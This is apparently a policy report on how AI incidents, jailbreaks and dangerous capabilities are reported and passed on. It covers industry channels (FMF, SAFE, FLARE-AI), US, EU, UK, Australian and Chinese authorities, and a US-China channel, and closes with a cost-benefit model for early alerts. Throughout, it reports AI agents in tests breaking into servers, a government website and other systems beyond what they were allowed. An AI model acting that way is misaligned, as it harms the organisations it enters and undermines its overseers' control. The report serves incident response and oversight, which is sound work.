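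In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum set out nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive. They may improve their safeguards, monitoring and threat detection, look for the same weakness in their own systems, and prepare response plans. They may also use the information in evaluations, safety research, safety-specific training and internal safety policies. A company that learned of a new hacking capability in a rival's model could therefore test its own model for it, but could not use the information to plan a competing product.

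These limits also help protect the sender's intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law. The FMF says it has built legal and technical arrangements for both purposes but has published little about how they work.

The antitrust risk differs among the three kinds of information. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Jailbreaks and attackers' addresses closely resemble that information. Information about a capability of concern is a harder case, because it may show rivals what the developer will soon sell. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate on capabilities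 or release dates.

US officials have shown little enthusiasm for a special antitrust exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could help large companies keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, had asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), so the FMF's own arrangements have evidently not removed every doubt.

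### What the channel has carried

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF also used this material to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests about subjects such as biology or hacking that could serve a good or bad purpose. In May, the FMF added that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

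The FMF has not described any of those improvements. Its public statements also don't give the number of messages, how long members take to respond, or a deadline for sending a warning. The FMF could publish yearly totals and typical response times without revealing any jailbreaks. Outsiders can tell that the channel works as a shared library, since a company can assemble a collection of jailbreaks over months, but they can't tell whether it works for urgent warnings outside working hours.

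The closest thing to a documented alert predates the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the FMF helped notify researchers at other member companies. In its account, the FMF does not say whether those researchers heard before the public did.

The Hugging Face attack offers some indirect evidence about how well the channel worked. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the agreement. OpenAI knew by 5 July 2026 that agents in a test had taken over an internal server, and Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public statement. Anthropic may have received a private warning that didn't lead to a search, or received one at about the same time as the public statement. But an effective alarm channel would probably have prompted the search earlier.

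The FMF agreement clearly has one of the four features of a standing system, named recipients, though the public knows only which companies they are, not whether each has someone on duty. The three kinds of information limit what members may send, but they are a weak trigger because members are not obliged to report what they discover. The FMF has published no time limit. Its published terms for passing information on are mostly restrictions, and none of the nine permitted uses clearly covers warning a company outside the FMF.

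The researcher can't use the channel herself. Suppose she writes to the security-report address of one of the three members that evening, and somebody opens the message 61 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday. That company could tell the other two members within the hour or add the jailbreak to the next batch. The fourth company will learn of the jailbreak only if someone contacts it separately. The first member can probably do that, because it got the method from the researcher and not through the FMF, but the other two may be unable to pass on what they received.

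The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has acknowledged that too few companies take part in its information sharing. In February 2026 it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on the expansion. In late June its standing page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, didn't mention the restriction to members but named no outside participant. Even a successful pilot might not reach the fourth company, since a developer can publish a popular open-weight model without being at the frontier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but that body has no known role in sending alerts.

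### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in late July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face attack. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance. On 4 August, the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents and near misses. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting with Hugging Face, which had been attacked three weeks earlier.

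The draft specifies what triggers a report, which the FMF agreement does not. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. These rules would apply even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. The break-ins by Anthropic's models would therefore have counted, although the models' instructions described a closed test.

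Members would keep the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, the tools it called, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software around a model that lets it take actions, to an aircraft's flight recorder, because everything the agent does passes through it. An organisation that learned of a break-in after its own logs had expired could also use the developer's records to find out what the agent had done.

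Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give overlapping lists of the deadlines in the August draft. They differ mainly in that only Cybersecurity Dive mentions a 72-hour limit, which concerns customers, and only Axios mentions the first and last steps. Together they give this sequence:

- as soon as possible, the member notifies the organisations affected;
- within 72 hours, it notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data;
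- within four business days, it sends SAFE a confidential first report;
- within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow;
- within 90 days, it provides an update on repairs.

The people who most need the warning come first, but their deadline is the vaguest, except for customers whose data may be exposed. A developer can finish its investigation before notifying a victim and still argue that it did so "as soon as possible". The report to SAFE is a useful backstop. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) says the alliance would analyse the reports it receives and notify the parties affected. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If it had been a member and the four business days had run from that date, its report would have been due on 18 August, 23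 days before it emailed Services Australia. Someone at the exchange could then have asked whether the agency knew.

SAFE is also meant to turn incidents into material other companies can use. The Linux Foundation suggests it could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. Such material would suit agents better than the usual disclosure of software flaws, which ends with a patch and an identification number. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, points out that an agent's misbehaviour often has no patch and may not happen the same way twice. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since a company has no reason to publish a failed attempt.

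### Who has joined SAFE's backers

The alliance lacks the companies that matter most for this purpose. It had more than 120 member organisations by early August, including the French developer Mistral, which publishes open-weight models. But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Those four developers disclosed the roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions that Parnes counted between July and October. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the FMF, so it could in principle pass warnings between them, subject to the FMF's limits on use.

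At a conference in Prague in October, a questioner asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the alliance was merely symbolic. He conceded that companies would always ask whether sharing was in their commercial interest, and pointed to the number of members and to the hundreds more that the Linux Foundation was vetting. Those numbers are weak evidence that the alliance is more than symbolic, because a software company with no agents under test gives up little by joining. Some members may also have joined because the open letter that led to the alliance asked the White House to support open-source AI. OpenAI and Google signed the letter but did not join the alliance.

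The draft contains no safe harbour for companies that report. A week after publication, Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. He spoke before any company had to hand over a record of a break-in by its own agent.

SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as the alliance's current request for comments. No adopted or revised text seems to have appeared since, so the August deadlines are not yet binding and may change.

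The draft might not help with the Friday jailbreak even if the alliance adopted it unchanged. Independent researchers could take part, but the events that members must report are mainly intrusions and leaks, and no agent has broken into a system. If SAFE accepted the jailbreak as a near miss, a first report would be due by the following Thursday, about six days after the discovery. The fourth company would then receive a notice as an affected party, and the three FMF members might receive one too, since neither press account describes these notices as limited to companies that have joined. If a criminal used the jailbreak over the weekend to send an agent into a hospital's network, the intrusion would fit the draft's trigger much better, but the warning would come after the damage.

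### One report for several developers

FLARE-AI is an open-source form for outside researchers to report AI flaws. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it in July with support from the MIT AI Risk Initiative (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). They had surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that these collected different information and rarely exchanged reports. The channels are also hard to find, so many jailbreaks end up on social media. Someone who wants to warn a dozen organisations may need a day or more to fill in their forms.

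FLARE-AI replaces those forms with a single one. Its first questions establish whether the problem is a vulnerability or an incident, so the reporter doesn't have to decide. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The software then suggests relevant developers, security bodies and incident databases, and the reporter chooses among them.

The researcher could finish this on Friday night and list the fourth company as easily as the other three. Delivery is the weak point, because at launch FLARE-AI was a demonstration that sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For any other company, the researcher would have to download the report and send it herself. She would save the time spent on separate forms, but she would still need the right address and someone at the company to read the report before Monday.

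She would also have to send the report first to the four developers and perhaps a trusted security body, and to incident databases only after the repairs.

Besides a form, Longpre and Appel originally proposed a disclosure coordination centre that would receive flaw reports and direct them to everyone affected. Its staff could telephone a company that hadn't replied, or test whether a jailbreak also worked on models the researcher hadn't tried. Such tests matter because an attack that works on one model often works on another, and a researcher with limited time tests only a few. FLARE-AI provides the software for such a centre, but few recipients are connected so far.

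### Downloaded models and the planned AI-ISAC

Reaching the fourth company would solve only part of the problem. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter on Saturday and protect every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but businesses that downloaded the old one will keep running it until they hear about the problem and replace it. Some will have modified the model, so the correction may not work with their version. The developer often doesn't know who these businesses are, and neither the FMF nor FLARE-AI keeps a list of them. SAFE might reach some through the cloud providers and infrastructure operators it hopes to attract.

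An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets organisations in one sector, such as banking, exchange warnings about threats. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the Department of Homeland Security to lead the creation of an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. If it worked as planned, a hospital or power company could get a warning about a model it ran without having to follow the developer's announcements.

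The AI-ISAC's present status is unclear. When Meserole described the available channels to a House subcommittee in June 2026, he listed developers' direct contacts with the US government, the FMF agreement and the established ISACs, but no AI-ISAC. He argued that policymakers should strengthen these channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster. That is a good argument for companies that already have such relationships, as the FMF's members do, but the fourth company has none. The hospital would depend on its own sector's ISAC, which could warn it about the jailbreak only if one of the developers or the researcher had alerted that ISAC.

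## Channels to and between national authorities

Unlike a developer, a national authority that receives an alert may be able to order another company to act and to warn hospitals, councils or power companies that the developer has never dealt with. Few authorities can do both for AI. The EU's AI Office has strong powers over developers but no routine way to pass their lessons on to other companies. In the United States, CISA warns potential targets of cyberattacks, but AI developers have no general duty to tell it what their agents have done.

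### Whom an American developer would tell

Suppose a developer in California learns on a Friday evening that one of its agents has entered the network of a hospital in Ohio. As far as anyone knows, the agent has harmed nobody. The developer should call the hospital first. In early December 2026, the developer would then have five government offices to consider contacting: the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), CAISSI, a security centre at the NSA, CISA, and California's Office of Emergency Services.

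The SIF made the strongest demand when it declared on 9 October that disclosure was a national security obligation. Aydogan reports that the task force also demanded that the problem be fixed, and expressly denied that either step was voluntary. The legal basis for this is unclear. MeriTalk says President Trump set up the task force to coordinate AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. A body that makes recommendations can't normally impose duties on private companies, which takes a statute or an agency regulation issued under one. According to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), members discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first formal meeting on 15 October. A developer that kept quiet about the hospital would be defying the White House, but might not be breaking any reporting law.

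At that meeting the task force gave Emil Michael, a vice chair and under secretary at the Department of War, the job of building a reporting system for AI labs. Stan writes that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Covering jailbreaks takes it beyond the agencies' October practices. But because the system is meant for labs, a university researcher who found a jailbreak might still need a developer to report it.

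Michael was still describing progress on the system on 12 November. On 3 December members of the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. Afterwards the White House announced several dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

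None of the dates CNA reports concerns telling the government about an incident. The new teams could shorten the total delay, because detection took much longer than notification in the summer's cases, but a team that detected the hospital break-in within an hour would still have to work out whom to call.

The task force's recommendations are due about 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from 4 October, when Trump created it. Stan counts from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, as does Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That would move the date to 12 February. Either date is about four months after the task force demanded immediate disclosure. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

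### CAISSI, the NSA and CISA

The October practices already name recipients for a developer's voluntary reports. After making any reports the law requires, including those to CISA, the developer voluntarily notifies CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. National Law Review explains that the voluntary report should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, and not only on the system it compromised. One break-in can therefore produce two different reports, since a CISA analyst needs to know how the intruder got into the hospital, while a CAISSI engineer needs to know why an agent with some other task went there.

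Neither CAISSI nor the NSA centre regulates AI developers, so they can analyse a report and give advice but can't order a company to stop a test. Their arrangements for informing others are also at an early stage. NIST plans to set up a community in which organisations exchange lessons about AI incidents, and to study how AI-specific reporting and information sharing should work. MeriTalk notes that NIST's road map has no deadlines. At the workshop behind that plan, participants warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Such a community could help other developers prevent similar break-ins later, but it wouldn't warn other potential targets, such as hospitals, while an incident is under way.

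For now, the practices leave most urgent warnings to the developer. The developer should notify every party whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through to reach its final target. It should also give their security staff timelines and transcripts. NIST, NSA and CISA also ask developers to open a channel for reports from affected third parties. A hospital that noticed the agent first could then contact the company directly, if it knew which company to contact.

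CISA is better equipped to pass on a warning. On 9 November it released a new version of its cyber incident reporting form. The questions now use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so analysts can connect reports that would otherwise look unrelated. In MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), senior CISA official Chris Butera said the agency uses such reports to identify new campaigns and warn potential targets. Pogorelec's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) adds that the form drops duplicate questions and helps analysts decide which reports to handle first. If the agent had entered six hospitals and each had filled in the form, CISA might have recognised that one intruder was behind all six before the developer did.

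But the Ohio hospital doesn't have to fill in the form. Only federal civilian agencies must report at present, and on 11 November the White House was still reviewing the rule that would extend the duty to critical infrastructure. The form also suits some AI incidents poorly, because its questions cover malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. If an agent fills in real visa applications because the practice site won't load, the incident involves none of these in the usual sense.

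### California and a proposal for a single agency

California's Office of Emergency Services receives mandatory reports under SB 53, but state officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, and the hospital break-in probably would too. Zhang and colleagues expect the 24-hour rule on imminent danger to let the state start an emergency response quickly when an incident does qualify. This is plausible because the office usually handles fires and earthquakes. SB 53 allows but doesn't require the office to forward a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The law doesn't let the office order a developer to shut down an agent, although the state's attorney general can seek fines.

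*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes bringing these functions together in one government agency. A developer would notify the agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate an emergency containment and demand the information it needed to find the cause. In the hospital case, the developer would make one call to the agency, which could then start warning others.

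The trigger for reporting is also unusual. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", and any event that weakened a claim in it would be an incident. If the case claimed that the model couldn't break into well-defended networks, and a researcher later showed that it could, the developer would have to report this even if nobody had attacked anything. The weakness is that the duty depends on what the developer claimed, so an agency would have to reject vague cases before release.

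### Europe's AI Office and the scientific panel

The AI Office has more power over a developer than any of the American recipients. It receives the serious-incident reports required by Article 55 of the AI Act, as do national authorities where appropriate. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A report could lead to an order, but the Office would first have to establish that the model justified one.

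A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can also start this process by sending the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classed as having systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the provider. The Commission then informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may use its powers to investigate.

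A qualified alert requires no incident and no admission by the developer, so it is the closest thing in the Act to a hazard alert. For example, a panel member who read about the Toronto researchers' computer worm could propose a qualified alert, even though nobody had to report the worm.

The procedure is less suited to urgent warnings outside office hours. The panel has to assemble its reasons before it writes to the Commission, and the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to respond. The experts also need a way to learn of the danger. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but they need grounds for the request, which will be hard to find when the model exists only inside a company. Even the Commission learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press.

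### Product-safety alerts between member states

The AI Act also connects to an older European system that does have a rule for relaying alerts. A national authority that receives a report of a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. Under Article 73, authorities send this notice through the procedure they use for other dangerous products, which relies on Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. Safety Gate passes notices about products such as toys and electrical appliances to every member state. If a French authority found that a medical AI system was giving dangerous advice, its German counterpart could learn of it without waiting for complaints from German patients.

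This link is part of the postponed high-risk rules, so it applies to almost no AI systems yet. It doesn't cover reports about general-purpose models, so it won't apply when an agent escapes from a frontier developer's test.

The AI Office could, without new powers, send other developers an anonymised description of what went wrong. This would provide some of the industry-wide sharing that GovAI recommends.

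### Britain's institute and Australia's reforms

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body inside a government department. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers and has no power to order a recall. Its strength is that government staff can discover dangers themselves. They did so in the July 2026 tests, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, so the institute didn't have to wait for a company to decide that the event was reportable. But other companies learn about a finding on one developer's model only if the institute chooses to tell them or publish its results.

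Australia is moving from voluntary towards mandatory reporting of AI security incidents. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed the Medicare breach. The government will consider requiring companies to notify authorities of AI security incidents within a set time, according to UA.News, citing *The Guardian*. The requirement could cover misbehaving models as well as cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator.

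The government has accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory notice, which is less than a decision to introduce it. It will consider prompt notice alongside five other duties for AI companies:

- keep safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent assessments of models;
- publish safety frameworks;
- respond to changes in standards and rules.

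Officials will also examine new criminal offences. One could apply to a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful actions its model carried out. Such an offence might make companies more careful, but it could also make their lawyers more reluctant to approve an early notice.

If the law requires reports only of serious harm, it could exclude the Medicare breach that prompted the reform. Albanese called the breach's privacy consequences minor, and the available evidence suggested that the agent had obtained no citizen's personal data. The law will also have to say who receives the first message. If it had required OpenAI to write to both Services Australia and the Australian Cyber Security Centre at once, slow handling of the message at one agency would not have delayed the other.

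### China's time limits

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for public monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe what a company should do before, during and after an emergency. The guidelines also recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

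The guidelines are not binding. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparation for AI emergencies underdeveloped. Most of the country's existing rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. Following the guidelines would better prepare a company to notice an escaped agent, but the strict deadlines come from a different set of rules.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, put national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents into force on 1 November 2025. An operator of critical infrastructure has at most one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident to the authority responsible for its sector and to the police. If the incident is major, that authority has another 30 minutes to tell the Cyberspace Administration and the public security ministry. Most other operators have four hours to tell their provincial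 cyberspace office, which has one hour to pass on a major incident. National authorities should therefore hear of a major incident within an hour and a half from critical infrastructure operators and within five hours from most others.

Nobody can establish much about a break-in within an hour, so the measures allow staged notice, in which an operator reports the basic facts first and adds the cause and likely effects later. They bind the official who receives the report as well as the company that sends it. If Services Australia had worked under a similar rule, a major incident could not have waited over a weekend before reaching national cybersecurity officials.

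However, these deadlines apply to whoever operates the affected network, so they help little when that operator hasn't noticed the incident. If a Chinese developer's agent entered a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it if it found out, but it isn't clear that the developer would have to. The voluntary Chinese AI commitments don't fill this gap either. Seventeen companies promised in December 2024 to manage vulnerabilities and fix them promptly, but the part of the pledge that Zhang and colleagues quote doesn't cover warning others.

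The table sets out these routes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Recipient | How a report arrives | What the recipient can do | Whom it tells next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI and the NSA centre (US) | Voluntarily, from developers | Analyse it and advise | NIST plans a community for exchanging lessons |
| CISA (US) | Required from federal civilian agencies, voluntary for most others | Connect related attacks | Potential targets |
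| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Required from frontier developers if the incident qualifies | Review it and prepare an emergency response | Federal and state bodies, if it chooses |
| AI Office (EU) | Required from providers of models with systemic risk; also by qualified alert | Demand information, evaluate a model, start steps to restrict or recall it | The AI Board after a qualified alert; no routine sharing with other developers |
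| AI Security Institute (UK) | From its own tests and voluntary contact with developers | Investigate and publish | Whomever it chooses |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Voluntarily from AI developers, with a duty under consideration | Help to respond | Other government offices |
| Sector authorities or provincial cyberspace offices (China) | Required from operators of affected networks, within one or four hours | Coordinate the response | The Cyberspace Administration, within 30 to 60 minutes for major incidents |

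### How Mythos Preview reached two capitals

A dangerous capability that testers find before a model's release has no victim who might notice it, as a break-in does, so another government may hear of it only from an announcement. This happened between the United States and China with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in spring 2026. The newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites officials who said the model's debut had alarmed both governments. The alarm led to quiet discussions, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, about reviving talks on an emergency channel.

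Beijing seems to have been alerted by the debut of Anthropic's model. China and the United States had no dedicated channel for AI warnings at that point, and a senior US official said the form of one was "yet to be determined". Washington was better placed because Anthropic is an American company and could brief officials before announcing the model. But no US rule required a fast warning about a capability alone, so Anthropic could decide when to give any briefing.

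Notice to other authorities depended on how the company released the model. The risk report under the EU's Code is due only before a model goes on the European market. A company that gives a preview only to selected partners might argue that the model is not yet on the market, and the AI Office could then learn of the capability on the same day as everyone else. California might have had to wait for the next periodic summary. US federal authorities could therefore learn of such a finding weeks before those in the EU, California or China without anyone breaking a rule.

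### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this a week later, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. In September officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive.

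On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), treats the incident channel as separate from the dialogue, in which the two countries exchange views on risks and benefits. The next session of the dialogue was due by November.

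More than six weeks later, the United States and China were still setting up the channel. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides were establishing a direct link so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release. A finding like the one about Mythos Preview is not an incident, so it would probably be raised in those talks rather than over the direct link, but the talks take place every few months, which makes them a slow way to send a warning.

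In these accounts the officials gave the channel's purpose but not the details that will decide whether it works: which office would answer at either end, what would count as serious and how soon a warning would be due. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, would put the channel in civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt contact between armed forces. There is a precedent in August 2022, when Beijing suspended a hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards. Their defence officials opened separate talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026.

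The same recommendations would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms. This is sensible because neither government will use the channel to announce its own attack, but in the first hours it may be unclear whether an attack was deliberate. After Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had entered its systems, it took several days to learn whose agent it was. If an American agent entered a Chinese hospital's systems, the most useful message from the US government might be that the agent could be American, that its actions appeared unintended, and that investigators were still checking. The exclusion should therefore apply only once both governments know that an attack was deliberate.

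### Notice within 48 hours

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* gives a more exact design. Each government would voluntarily notify the other within 48 hours of an incident, using existing secure contact points. The main purpose is to keep an accident from looking like an attack. Any one of three results would trigger a notice:

- an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person;
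- it causes more than $200,000 in economic losses;
- it seriously breaches critical infrastructure, or disrupts it for more than an hour.

The notice would contain a short summary, a description of the model, the type of failure, its effects, the planned next steps and whether the problem was contained. Reports would stay confidential and carry no penalties. The proposal names the US AISI (now CAISI) and a Chinese counterpart, CNAISDA, as coordinators. Developers from both countries would review the reports together. Companies might resist this because they would be showing their failures to competitors.

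The thresholds are low enough to be useful. A government that waited for a catastrophe as California defines it would warn the other government far too late. But the 48-hour limit runs from the incident rather than its discovery, so a government can't meet it if nobody in the country notices the incident in time.

Even if the time limit for one government to warn the other ran from discovery, meeting it would depend on companies reporting quickly to their own government. A developer could meet California's usual 15-day limit, or New York's coming 72-hour one, and still make Washington miss a 48-hour deadline. Under China's cyber rules, a report of a major incident would reach Beijing within hours, but only if the operator of the affected network had detected it. The US government can only pass on warnings it has received, so Michael's reporting process matters to the channel with China as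 well.

### The network of AI institutes

Most countries have no such bilateral channel. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of them, at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report found particularly evident gaps in sharing risk information across borders and practising joint responses. The assessment used public information up to 31 August 2026, so it would have missed confidential arrangements and does not include the US-China announcement, which came later.

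*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that governments must escalate an incident early enough for other countries to help contain it. An obvious route for escalation is the international network of AI institutes, which began work in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU, but not China. The institutes have concentrated on testing methods, and most have no power over developers, but their staff understand the models and know one another. They could send a technical warning without first settling who was to blame.

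The Medicare breach shows how that might have helped. Australia's AI Safety Institute had heard about it by 19 September. It could have told its Canadian counterpart that day, in a short message, that an agent looking for public data had broken into a government website. Nine days later, the Canadian government heard from Transluce about the attempts on its national library and archives.

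## When to send an alert about an unclear threat

If Australia's AI Safety Institute had written to its Canadian counterpart on 19 September 2026, it could not have said whether an agent had tried any Canadian website. The sender of an early alert often knows that something has happened but not whether the recipient is affected, and must choose between writing now and investigating further.

What the message should contain depends on which of four things the sender doesn't know:

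- Whether the finding is real. An alarm may come from a logging error, or a tester may have misread a transcript. The message should go to the few people who can check, with a narrow question, such as whether a server received traffic from a certain address on a certain night.
- How severe it is. If testers have confirmed a behaviour but can't tell how much damage it could do, the message should give the worst outcome they consider plausible and a cheap precaution, such as changing passwords.
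- Who is exposed. This message has to reach many organisations that will turn out to be unaffected, so it should list signs that each can look for in its own records.
- Whether other developers' systems share it. Other developers need to know the conditions in which the behaviour appeared, so that they can try to reproduce it.

On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents in a test had taken over an internal server. It could have warned other developers that day, even though it didn't know how much harm the agents could do, which outside organisations were exposed, or whether Anthropic's models would behave the same way.

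### Weighing early notice against a false alarm

Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real. If it is real, telling others now instead of after the investigation brings a benefit *B*, mainly the harm they avoid in the meantime. If it isn't, the alert costs *C*, which includes the hours that recipients spend checking. On average, early notice gains society *pB* and costs it (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

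*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

With *B* = 100 and *C* = 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%, so an alert with a 19 in 20 chance of being wrong would still be barely worth sending. All the values in these examples are illustrative.

*B* counts only what others gain from hearing now rather than later. If a flaw can do no harm until a model's release next month, taking a week to investigate adds little risk. *B* might then be 5 instead of 100, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

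The threshold also differs between recipients, because a false alarm does more damage when it reaches the whole public than when it reaches a hospital's security team. If public notice raised *C* to 50, the threshold for publishing would be 33%. A developer that thought there was a 10% chance that its agent had entered the hospital should then tell the hospital but not publish.

A developer weighs its own gains and losses, which differ from society's. It captures only a part of the benefit, *b*, because most of the harm that a warning prevents would have fallen on other people. It bears a cost *c* if the alarm is false, and it pays a private cost *k*, such as legal exposure, whether or not the hazard is real. It gains from sending the alert when

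*p* > (*c* + *k*)/(*b* + *c*).

If *b* = 20, *c* = 5 and *k* = 10, the threshold is 15/25, or 60%. When *p* is between 5% and 60%, a warning would benefit society, but the developer has a reason to withhold it. An executive in that position might sincerely say that the company needs more facts, because more facts could push *p* above 60%.

If *k* is larger than *b*, no amount of investigation will make reporting worthwhile for the developer. With *k* = 25, the threshold would be 120%, so the developer would lose by reporting even a hazard it was certain about.

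A confidential early warning reduces both the embarrassment of a false alarm and the developer's legal risk, because only a few engineers read it. Cutting *c* to 1 and *k* to 2 lowers the developer's threshold to 3/21, or about 14%. Confidentiality may also reduce *B*, the benefit to society, because fewer people hear the warning. But even if *B* fell by half, society's threshold would rise only to about 9%, so most of the gap between the two thresholds would close.

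The calculation relies on the developer's own estimate of *p*, and a developer that would rather not report may set it too low. It also treats each alert separately, although a recipient who has just dealt with ten false alarms may read the next alert less carefully.

### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose developers' monitors and testers produce 1,000 signals, of which 20 (2%) are real hazards. Staff send alerts for 90% of the real hazards and 10% of the false signals. Recipients then get 18 true alerts and 98 false ones, so about 15% of the alerts are real.

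The staff judged nine in ten signals correctly, but more than five in six of their alerts were false because real hazards were rare. If 10% of the signals had been real hazards, the same staff would have sent 90 true alerts and 90 false ones.

With the illustrative values above, the 116 alerts are still worth sending as a group, because 15% of them are real, about three times society's threshold of 5%. Of the 884 signals the staff held back, only two were real, or about 0.2%, which is far too few to justify passing them all on.

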